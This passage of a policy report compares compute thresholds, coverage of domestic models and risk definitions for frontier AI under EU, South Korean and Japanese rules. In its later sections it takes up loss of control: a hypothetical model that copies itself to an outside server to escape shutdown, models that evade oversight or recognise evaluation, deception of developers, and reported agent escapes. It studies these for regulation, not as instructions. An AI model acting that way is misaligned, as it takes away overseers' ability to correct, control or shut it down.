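A system below 10^26 FLOP could still be high-impact AI, the category for sensitive uses. The Stimson Center points out that one system can fall into both this category and the compute-based one, and be subject to both sets of duties. But the high-impact category does little for catastrophic risks, because a general chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen falls outside the ten high-impact fields that Bae, Kim & Lee list.

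### South Korea's draft notice and modified models

The ministry's safety notice is supposed to settle who must comply with the duties and how to count compute. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the notice since the August 2026 draft. If it has not, only the non-binding guidelines cover when to assess cumulative compute and what to include in it.

Under Article 3 of the draft notice, the duties fall on the developer of a covered system and on any operator whose "substantial change" turns a system into a covered one. BSA objects that this could produce an odd result. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and another company fine-tunes it with a further 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the system also meets the other two criteria, the second company must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, including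 those that arose in the original training, about which it may know very little. The original developer has no duties under Article 32 because its model was below the threshold.

BSA wants the ministry to limit the second company's duties to risks its own changes create, much as the EU does for companies that modify general-purpose models. That would be fairer, but it would leave nobody responsible for risks from the original training. A better rule might also require the original developer to supply the information the second company lacks.

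This problem should be rare in practice, because fine-tuning with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would cost over $8 million at the rental price assumed above, and the original model would already have to be close to the threshold. More often, it is unclear which changes to a model already above the threshold make someone else responsible for it. BSA complains that the draft notice does not define a substantial change. According to Eichen, the guidelines do give examples, such as fine-tuning that alters the system's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, and new deployment conditions that expand its use. Some of these changes involve almost no computation. Criteria like these track danger better than a fixed fraction of the original compute would, but they are harder to apply consistently.

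### Japan's approach without a threshold

Japan uses a "risk-based approach" instead of a threshold. Under the government's guideline for AI businesses, published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, a company should assess how severe and how likely the possible harms are in its field and manner of use, then match its precautions to those risks. One stated aim is to avoid precautions that would hold back the use of AI or its benefits.

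A company that followed this advice would take stronger precautions with a small model that could help someone make a weapon than with a much larger model that could not. Neither the EU's presumption nor South Korea's threshold makes that distinction. But the company estimates the risk itself, and no legal duty depends on its estimate.

### Working out where a model falls

The standard estimate from the first section, 6 × parameters × training tokens, is enough to place a model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

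6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of South Korea's. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model's training compute depends on how many parameters it uses on each token, not on its total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly suggest that the presumption applied.

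| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU presumption | South Korea's compute criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large dense model | 2 trillion | 42 trillion | 5 × 10^26 | Applies | Met |
| Large dense model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Applies | Not met |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Does not apply | Not met |
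| Small distilled model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Does not apply | Not met |

The small model in the table would still be a general-purpose model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video together indicate a general-purpose model. Technology's Legal Edge adds that a smaller or more efficient variant counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from met the test. The provider would therefore have the basic duties, such as documentation, but not those for systemic risk.

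It is harder to tell which of the strongest models of 2026 are caught, because leading developers rarely publish parameter counts or training compute. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) says that officials presented the safety duties as a world first when South Korea's act took effect in January. The ministry reportedly held that no existing model qualified. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that estimate is roughly right, the ministry could be right only if Grok 4 failed one of the other criteria, which seems unlikely for one of the leading models of its day. Perhaps the ministry did not want to rely on an outside estimate. A regulator that depends on developers to disclose their compute may not know how many models its law covers.

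The models that leading developers released in late 2026 very probably exceed 10^25 FLOP. Several probably exceed 10^26 too, but without published figures this is a guess.

### How well compute picks out dangerous models

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises South Korea's compute threshold as a blunt obligation. It recommends that regulators set outcomes for AI systems and test whether the systems achieve them. The criticism has force, since compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its outputs, which are what the public cares about. But tests cannot replace a threshold entirely, because testing is expensive and someone has to decide which of the thousands of available models to test.

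Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. This can greatly improve a model's coding or mathematics after pre-training. It also uses computation differently from pre-training, because the model must generate each attempt before learning from it. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning takes about six more.

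Recital 111 in the EU and the draft notice in South Korea both count this computation. At eight operations per parameter per token, the 400-billion-parameter model above would need about 20 trillion tokens of such practice to reach South Korea's threshold. The draft notice makes an exception for computation that did not materially improve performance. A developer that discards most of the attempts might therefore argue that generating them did not count, even though it had to generate many to find the few worth learning from.

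The more serious problem, which counting operations correctly does not solve, is that a given amount of reinforcement learning may add more dangerous capability than the same amount of pre-training. A developer could use a modest amount of computation to teach a model to find software vulnerabilities. This would barely change the model's total FLOP but might greatly increase the damage it could do to a hospital's network.

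Distillation is harder still for a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The 8-billion-parameter student in the table used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of its own. Suppose the teacher was the 2-trillion-parameter model and it processed all 15 trillion tokens to show the student what to predict. That took:

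2 × (2 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The student is well above the EU's threshold if the teacher's computation counts, and at about a fourteenth of the threshold if it doesn't. The reference to synthetic data in Recital 111 favours counting the computation a teacher uses to generate text for a student, and the same reasoning should extend to a teacher that supplies predictions. But if the teacher generated only one trillion tokens of examples, it would use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would fall below the threshold even with that computation included. A developer that used another company's model through an online interface might be unable to do the calculation because it would not know the teacher's size.

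One reply is that the teacher is usually a covered model itself, so its developer has already had to assess the dangerous capabilities the student might inherit. This is a good answer when one company makes both models and controls access to them. It is much weaker when a different company makes the student or publishes its weights, because the teacher's safeguards may not carry over.

Another reply is that the threshold is only meant to be a first filter. This fairly describes the EU's law, under which a provider can argue that its model should be exempt despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that used little compute. If the distilled student matched frontier models, the Commission could designate it based on its benchmark results and autonomy, provided the Commission found out in time.

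Under South Korea's law, the criteria on technology and risk can exempt a system above the compute threshold but cannot bring in one below it. The government could lower the threshold in the decree, but to cover the student based on its own compute, it would have to go below 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would also bring in many older and weaker models. The law would then rely almost entirely on the other two criteria to separate the dangerous models from the rest. The National Assembly would have to amend Article 32 to cover small models based on their capabilities.

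## Whether the regions' own models are covered

Compute thresholds apply to developers wherever they are based, but most of the largest training runs take place in the United States and China. Based on published figures, South Korea's safety duties do not yet apply to any Korean model. The EU's systemic-risk duties probably apply to only one European developer, the French company Mistral. Japan has no threshold.

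The standard estimate puts the best-documented models from the three regions below both thresholds. The table also includes Apertus, a public research model from Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

| Model | Home | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of South Korea's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | France | 24 billion | 8 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
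| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% | 2.0% |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% | 1.6% |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | 2.2% |

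### Mistral and the European threshold

Mistral's larger models are closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the company has not published how many tokens it trained them on. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, is a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so training it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than that for Llama 3.1, released the same month, and Epoch AI has estimated Mistral Large 2's training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is right, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, though Mistral has until August 2027 to comply because the model was already on the market in August 2025.

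Its successor is harder to classify. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion on each token, so it would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would have taken a little over three months to reach 10^25 operations. That is a plausible length for a training run, so the model could be on either side of the threshold and may be free of the duties that apply to its predecessor.

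Mistral could easily go well past the threshold. In 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips newer than the H200. Even at the H200's speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 16 days. The EU also plans publicly supported "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

A European developer whose model exceeds the threshold might still avoid the duties. Mistral, for example, could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model trails the most advanced ones. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) offers some evidence for this, reporting that by August only the United States, China and South Korea had 2026 entries on Epoch AI's list of notable models. A foreign developer that had fallen behind could make the same argument, so the rule does not favour European companies as such.

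### South Korea's sovereign models

South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, runs a contest, the sovereign AI foundation model project, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign models. The state gives the teams GPUs (the chips used for training) and data, and eliminates some of the teams roughly every six months. In August 2026, a week before it eliminated Motif Technologies, the ministry announced that Epoch AI had listed the latest models of all four teams still in the contest as notable: LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open2 250B and Motif's Motif-3. The ministry took this as a sign of world-class competitiveness.

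A.X K2 is the easiest model to check because SK Telecom's paper *A.X K2* gives both the parameters used per token and the number of training tokens. These figures imply 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone, and later training is unlikely to have raised the total to even the EU's threshold. Supervised fine-tuning on 60.6 billion tokens added less than 1%. Reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts, and would have needed more than 300 million tokens per prompt to reach that threshold.

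The previous model, A.X K1, had the same number of active parameters, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). A.X K2 therefore used about a fifth less computation in pre-training. Yet its score rose from 8.3% to 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and from 1% to 45.8% on Apex, a difficult mathematics test. If Korean developers keep improving their data and methods like this, their models could become much more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

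K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. LG AI Research's *K EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B* doesn't give the number of training tokens, but the model would need about 45 trillion to reach the EU's threshold and 450 trillion to reach South Korea's. LG made the model by enlarging an earlier one and continuing to train it, so the total should include the computation used to train the earlier model. Even with that included, the total is almost certainly below South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations and probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

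The amount of state support also limits what the teams can do. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 GPUs for the second half of 2026, worth around 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, six months of uninterrupted training would use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With chips twice as fast, a team could pass the EU's threshold but would reach only about an eighth of South Korea's.

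None of these models therefore seems to fall under Article 32 of South Korea's act. The government is paying for a public chatbot service built on domestic models, with capacity for about 10 million users a day. Having that many users could count towards a model's designation in the EU, but not in South Korea.

SK Telecom and LG may have more duties as model developers in the EU than at home. Both released their models' weights under an open licence that permits commercial use, and both models were trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. K-EXAONE 2.0 also supports seven official EU languages. If the companies have placed these models on the EU market, they need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, although the open licence exempts them from some of the documentation.

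### The planned frontier programme

The government does not expect the sovereign model project to catch up with the frontier. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said in October that giving companies about 1,000 GPUs each would not be enough (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry plans a separate programme with about 4.7 trillion won in state equity investment, which private investors would have to match. Ryu called parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic aim and set the goal of coming close to China's best open models.

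Most of the money, 3.85 trillion won, would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and another 800 billion won would buy about a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). As of October, the ministry planned to invite applications as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipients around February (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The programme is part of a larger ambition set out in the National AI Strategy Committee's national action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which calls for at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028 and a national superintelligence institute.

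Ten thousand chips would be enough to cross South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the H200's speed they would reach it in less than ten months, and Vera Rubin chips are several times faster. The first Korean model covered by Article 32 could therefore be one the government paid for.

But the programme could also meet its goal without reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because China's best open models use relatively little computation for their size. LG lists DeepSeek-V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token. A model with that design would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. If the Korean team copies the Chinese approach, its model could be among the strongest open models in the world without triggering any duties under Article 32.

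### Japan's domestic developers

Japan's government also supports domestic models, mainly through GENIAC, a programme that has subsidised computing for developers since 2024. Recipients include Preferred Networks, the Tokyo company behind PLaMo-100B, and the National Institute of Informatics, which led development of LLM-jp-3 172B. Both models date from 2024. Newer models may be larger, but Japanese developers have published nothing that suggests a training run near 10^26 FLOP.

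Japan plans to spend much more. The economy ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 included 387.3 billion yen for domestic foundation models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. In December 2025 Japanese media reported a plan to put about 1 trillion yen over five years into a domestic model with around a trillion parameters. A dense model of that size trained on 17 trillion tokens would reach South Korea's threshold. Its developer would have no new duties in Japan, but could have them in the EU and South Korea if it offered the model there.

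The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a proposal from Japan's governing party, says that a strategy limited to a domestic general-purpose model is insufficient. It recommends that Japan secure control over essential parts of the supply chain, including chips, data and electricity, and use the best foreign technology for the rest. If Japan follows this advice, it will depend on foreign frontier models for many purposes, and its AI act gives it little power over their developers.

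### The complaint that only foreigners are bound

A duty that applies only to foreign companies spares domestic developers the expense of complying and gives the public some protection from the most powerful models. But it can hurt domestic companies that use those models, because a foreign developer may pass on its compliance costs, delay a release or leave the market. *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"* (최 and 안, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, warned in August that losing access to the best foreign models would put almost every industry at a disadvantage. He was arguing for domestic frontier models, but the same concern is a reason for governments to be careful about driving foreign ones away.

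Foreign governments may also object. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and complained that such rules spared Chinese companies. In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital-services laws would not discriminate against American companies. American companies could use similar arguments against compute thresholds, though none of these statements was specifically about them.

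The usual reply is that a threshold depends on what a developer builds, not where the developer comes from. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has similarly defended the EU's digital rules by saying they are the same for European, American and Asian companies. There is some support for this reply in Europe, where the presumption probably applies to at least one of Mistral's models. South Korea has no such example yet, but it can point out that an American president used 10^26 FLOP first, which makes it hard to argue that Seoul chose the figure to target American companies.

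In sectors that a country has agreed to open under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, identical rules can still discriminate if they favour domestic suppliers over foreign competitors offering similar services. A Korean chatbot below the threshold may compete for the same customers as an American one above it. South Korea would then have to justify treating them differently, most plausibly by showing that the larger model is more dangerous.

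Compute is weak evidence for that, as the two A.X models show. American companies may have a stronger complaint about their Chinese competitors, some of whose models get similar results with far less compute and so stay below the compute threshold. The EU is better able to address this than South Korea, because the Commission can designate such models.

European developers have complained that the rules hurt them too. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models, and after the political agreement on the Act, President Macron warned that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other European executives in asking for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models. The EU did not pause those rules, and Mistral later signed the Code of Practice.

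### When the government owns part of the developer

A covered Korean model would give MSIT a conflict of interest. The ministry administers the AI Basic Act, but it also runs the frontier programme and would be responsible for making it succeed. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that failure could seriously affect the national economy. The government has also switched from grants to equity, so the state would own part of the company. If the model proved dangerous, an order suspending it would reduce the value of the state's investment and damage a project the minister had championed.

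When the heads of several leading American companies backed a slower pace of AI development in September, Bae replied that South Korea was in no position to slow down, and that slowing down means something different for a country that is still catching up. He also said that AI needs brakes that work, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. But in its 2027 budget, the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, according to figures obtained by a member of parliament and reported by 박 (2026) in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. Hardware costs explain part of the gap, but the figures still suggest that the government has much more at stake in the models than in their supervision.

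Europe separates these roles better. France's public investment bank has a stake in Mistral, but the Commission enforces the systemic-risk rules, so the French government cannot itself spare the company from enforcement. It can still lobby the Commission, which has its own reasons to want a successful European developer.

South Korea could reduce the conflict by making independent safety tests a condition of the investment, whether or not the model reaches 10^26 FLOP. As an investor, the government could require the tests by contract before training starts. In October it had not yet settled the selection criteria. Amending the act would also cover models without state funding. In August ten opposition lawmakers proposed letting the government designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법'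 개정안 10여건*). Depending on the final criteria, this power could cover a capable Korean model that used little compute, but the decision would rest with a government that may have funded the model.

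## How the rules name loss of control and weapons risks

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, but the voluntary Code of Practice lists four dangers that signatories must always assess, including weapons and loss of control. South Korea's rules refer to harm to life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Japan's non-binding guidance refers mainly to unlawful use and malfunctions.

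### The EU's definition of systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the meaning of that term determines what they have to look for. Article 3(65) defines it through three conditions, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) separates out:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, those at the level of the most advanced models.
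- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model and sell the results.

This definition mentions neither weapons nor loss of control. An epidemic started with a model's help would easily count as harm to public health, but the first condition, that the risk be specific to advanced models, is harder to apply. People made biological weapons long before AI existed, so a provider might argue that this risk doesn't meet it. The more natural reading is that the condition refers to the danger such models add, because otherwise it would exclude most of the dangers listed in the Act's recitals.

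That list is in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110*. It includes deliberate misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. It also covers models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and disinformation. The recital, as reproduced by DATUREX, also states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its life.

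The recital attributes its list to "international approaches", and much of the wording matches the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 agreed in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. A recital only guides interpretation, but a provider that ignored biological weapons would struggle to argue that they were not a systemic risk. The Commission reads the Act the same way in a July 2025 press release quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

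### The four specified risks

The Code turns part of the recital's list into a minimum. As CSET explains, providers that follow it must always assess four "specified" risks, whatever else they find:

- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started, or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
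- Loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

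The CBRN definition covers both the novice who could not otherwise begin making a weapon and the trained biologist who could already make one but could make it deadlier with the model's help. A provider that measured only how much its model helped novices would miss the second danger.

The definition of loss of control is unusual because it does not require anyone to be harmed. It depends on whether people can still control the model, so a model that people could no longer shut down would meet the definition even if everything it then did was harmless. The other three definitions all involve attacks, accidents or the distortion of people's behaviour.

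The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had a longer list of six categories, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final Code lists automated research as one of many possible sources of risk, and its definition of loss of control refers to models that autonomously create or improve other models. Discrimination is no longer a separate category, but it remains among the examples and possible sources of risk that providers consider when they look for further risks.

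### How signatories look for other risks

Signatories start from the five types of harm in Article 3(65) and list the risks their model might pose. They must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material, and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare. They must also consider incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its Scientific Panel.

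Signatories then analyse the nature and sources of each risk. A risk's nature includes the three conditions in the definition, how fast the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could set it off. The Code lists 37 possible sources, including a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, its ability to evade oversight, a tendency to collude with other models, and how easily an attacker could remove its safeguards. Signatories use this analysis to decide which of the listed risks are systemic, then write scenarios of how each of these, and each of the four specified risks, might come about.

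The process gives a provider much more discretion over risks outside the four. Suppose many lonely people come to depend on a company's chatbot. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, so the company should put this risk on its initial list. But it might then drop the risk because much weaker chatbots can also make people dependent, which suggests that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The company cannot drop the risk of biological weapons, even if it believes its model is very poor at biology. It can only argue that the risk is small enough to justify a less detailed assessment.

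The Code also asks signatories to apply the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and to account for how quickly models are improving and spreading. This is particularly relevant to loss of control, since there are few past disasters to draw data from.

### South Korea's wording

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators to identify, assess and reduce "risks" but doesn't list any. Two other provisions come close to the dangers the EU lists. The high-impact category includes AI used to manage nuclear materials and facilities safely, but that has little to do with whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. Article 34 requires human oversight, but only of high-impact AI.

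The Enforcement Decree refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights when it sets out which systems are covered, and the draft safety notice of August 2026 uses the same words to define risk. According to BSA, Article 2 of the draft defines risk as the likelihood and potential severity of harm to someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any stage of the AI's life cycle. This broad definition does not exclude harm caused by malicious users.

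The draft's definition of a safety incident is less clear on that point. It adds serious harm to public safety, but applies when the harm results from "a failure of the AI or the like". A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not failed in the ordinary sense. The words "or the like" might cover misuse, but an operator could reasonably read them as covering only other technical faults.

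The remaining South Korean texts are not binding, so they cannot fill the gap. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry's January 2026 guidelines cover "reasonably foreseeable risks". Any examples they give are advice. The preface to the government's AI ethics principles, in *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'*, lists concerns about excessive reliance on AI, weaker human autonomy, fair payment for training data, changes to jobs, disinformation and environmental costs, but not about weapons or loss of control.

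The South Korean government knows about both dangers. At the May 2024 AI summit it co-hosted in Seoul, it joined other governments in a statement that mentioned both chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Korea AISI (2025), a set of slides by the Korean AI Safety Institute's director, includes loss of control and CBRN in the institute's own list of risks and raises the question of whether humans will be able to control general-purpose AI later. The slides also quote Article 12 of the act, which describes the institute's purpose more generally as protecting people's lives, bodies and property.

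Chio, Song and colleagues at the institute would like Korean rules to move closer to the EU's. Their *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* translates the Code into Korean and offers its concepts as a baseline for Korean law and guidelines, though not as an official position. One footnote describes systemic risk as a structural risk that arises from cumulative effects or interactions rather than a single accident. This resembles how economists use the term for banks, but the EU's definition has no such limit, so the footnote could cause trouble if the ministry adopted it. Under the EU's definition, a single release of a pathogen could qualify, and the Code specifically mentions risks that a small number of people or events can trigger.

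### Japan's wording

Article 3 of Japan's AI Promotion Act warns that AI used for improper purposes or in inappropriate ways could contribute to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. "Crime" would include making a biological weapon, but the other examples suggest the legislature had more ordinary harms in mind.

The guidelines of December 2025 are similar. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) summarises them as encouraging companies to identify, assess and mitigate the risk that people will misuse AI for unlawful purposes, and to address "unintended behaviour or malfunctions". Companies might warn users about misuse such as unfair discrimination and the spread of misinformation. The suggested safety tools include watermarks on AI-generated content, records of where content came from, and safeguards in the interface through which customers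 use a model. These mostly address fake images and harmful answers. The Basic Plan of the same month sets tasks for the government, so it could not oblige a developer to look for a particular danger either.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, with the aim of reducing physical, psychological and economic risks to society. The institute's evaluation guide turns this definition into ten perspectives for testing a system. One is harmful output, such as information about terrorism and crime, so a careful evaluator would probably ask a chatbot about pathogens. The ten do not include loss of control. Because the guide had concentrated on direct effects on users, the institute published a report in October 2025 on AI's effects on society as a whole, intended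 as a basis for designing future evaluations.

Japan's more specific wording is in the Hiroshima code, which the government's guidelines for AI businesses ask developers of the most advanced systems to follow. The code mentions CBRN weapons and self-replicating models in nearly the same words as Recital 110. The recital helps to interpret a binding duty in the EU, whereas the code and the guidelines are both voluntary.

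### A pathogen and a refusal to shut down

A provider that has signed the EU's Code must assess whether its model could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, because this is the standard case of lowering the barriers to a biological weapon. A provider that has not signed must still assess systemic risks under Article 55, and would have difficulty arguing, given Recital 110, that this risk is not systemic.

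In South Korea, the operator of a covered system must identify risks to life, which include deadly pathogens, but the rules do not specifically direct it to consider them. An operator could submit a long assessment of privacy leaks and bad medical advice, and the ministry would have to argue that omitting pathogens made the assessment inadequate. In Japan, a company that followed the guidelines on unlawful misuse should also identify the danger, but it has no obligation to look for it.

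Suppose that a different model learns that its developer is about to shut it down, copies itself to an outside server and keeps running, without hurting anyone. This fits the Code's definition of loss of control almost word for word, so a signatory has to consider the possibility in advance. A provider that has not signed has a better argument here than it had about the pathogen, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the EU market and a copied file may not have had one yet. But the definition includes foreseeable effects, and Recital 110 specifically mentions problems of control and self-replication.

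South Korea's draft definition covers this case only indirectly, because escaping a shutdown does not in itself harm anyone's life, physical safety or rights. The operator would have to reason that the escaped copy might later cause such harm, for example by attacking a hospital's network, and could leave the case out if it thought this far-fetched. In Japan, "unintended behaviour" fairly describes what the model did, but a watermark would not reveal that the model had copied itself.

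It is therefore more important for a law to name loss of control than to name weapons. Everyone recognises that a biological weapon threatens life, even if the law never mentions one. Loss of control is less directly tied to injury, so a duty based on injury is easier to read as excluding it. A developer is also unlikely to discover this risk by accident. A company preparing a chatbot for customers has little commercial reason to test how the model behaves when told it is about to be shut down.

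### Whether a list narrows attention

Listing specific risks can also draw attention away from others. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the Code's first draft, the model-sharing company Hugging Face argued that putting so much effort into the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It added that providers might handle those risks badly by testing only the model and ignoring how people use it. The company wanted the drafters to reconsider their approach and put transparency and shared evidence first.

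The point about evidence has weakened since then, because the agent escapes of summer 2026, which affected Hugging Face itself, are fairly direct evidence for at least two of the four risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

The point about context is stronger. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on what an employer asks it to do, and a laboratory test may not show this. The final Code tries to address this by asking providers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. But providers cannot foresee every employer's instructions, and discrimination is not among the risks they must always assess.

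The main reply to the objection is that developers may not test for risks that nobody names. Testing costs money and can produce results that delay a release, so a developer with a free choice has reasons to keep its list short. BSA, which represents developers, acknowledges a version of this problem in South Korea, warning that operators may assess fewer risks if they must report every one that materialises, however minor. A minimum list would at least prevent developers from leaving out the worst risks.

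There is some evidence that the Code's list has influenced developers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the Code's approach to identifying risks among the main advances on companies' earlier practice, partly because providers must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, hosts a collection that includes one developer's safety framework from August 2025. The framework uses the Code's four risks as its "primary" categories and commits the developer to identifying additional risks. The framework also gives the objection some support, since a company that calls four risks primary will probably spend less on the rest.

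A law can define risk broadly and still list a few dangers that everyone must check for. South Korea's ministry could add such a list to its safety notice without asking the National Assembly to amend the act. BSA has instead asked the ministry to define both risks and incidents by concrete harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage.

California's Senate Bill 53, which BSA cites for comparison, goes further. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If South Korea adopted BSA's list of harms alone, a model copying itself to an outside server would not count as a safety incident until it had killed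 or injured someone or caused serious damage.

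## What a covered developer must do

Once a developer knows that its model is covered and which dangers to look for, it has to act on them. The EU's rules for this are by far the most detailed. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
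- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail for the companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into a procedure with ten commitments.

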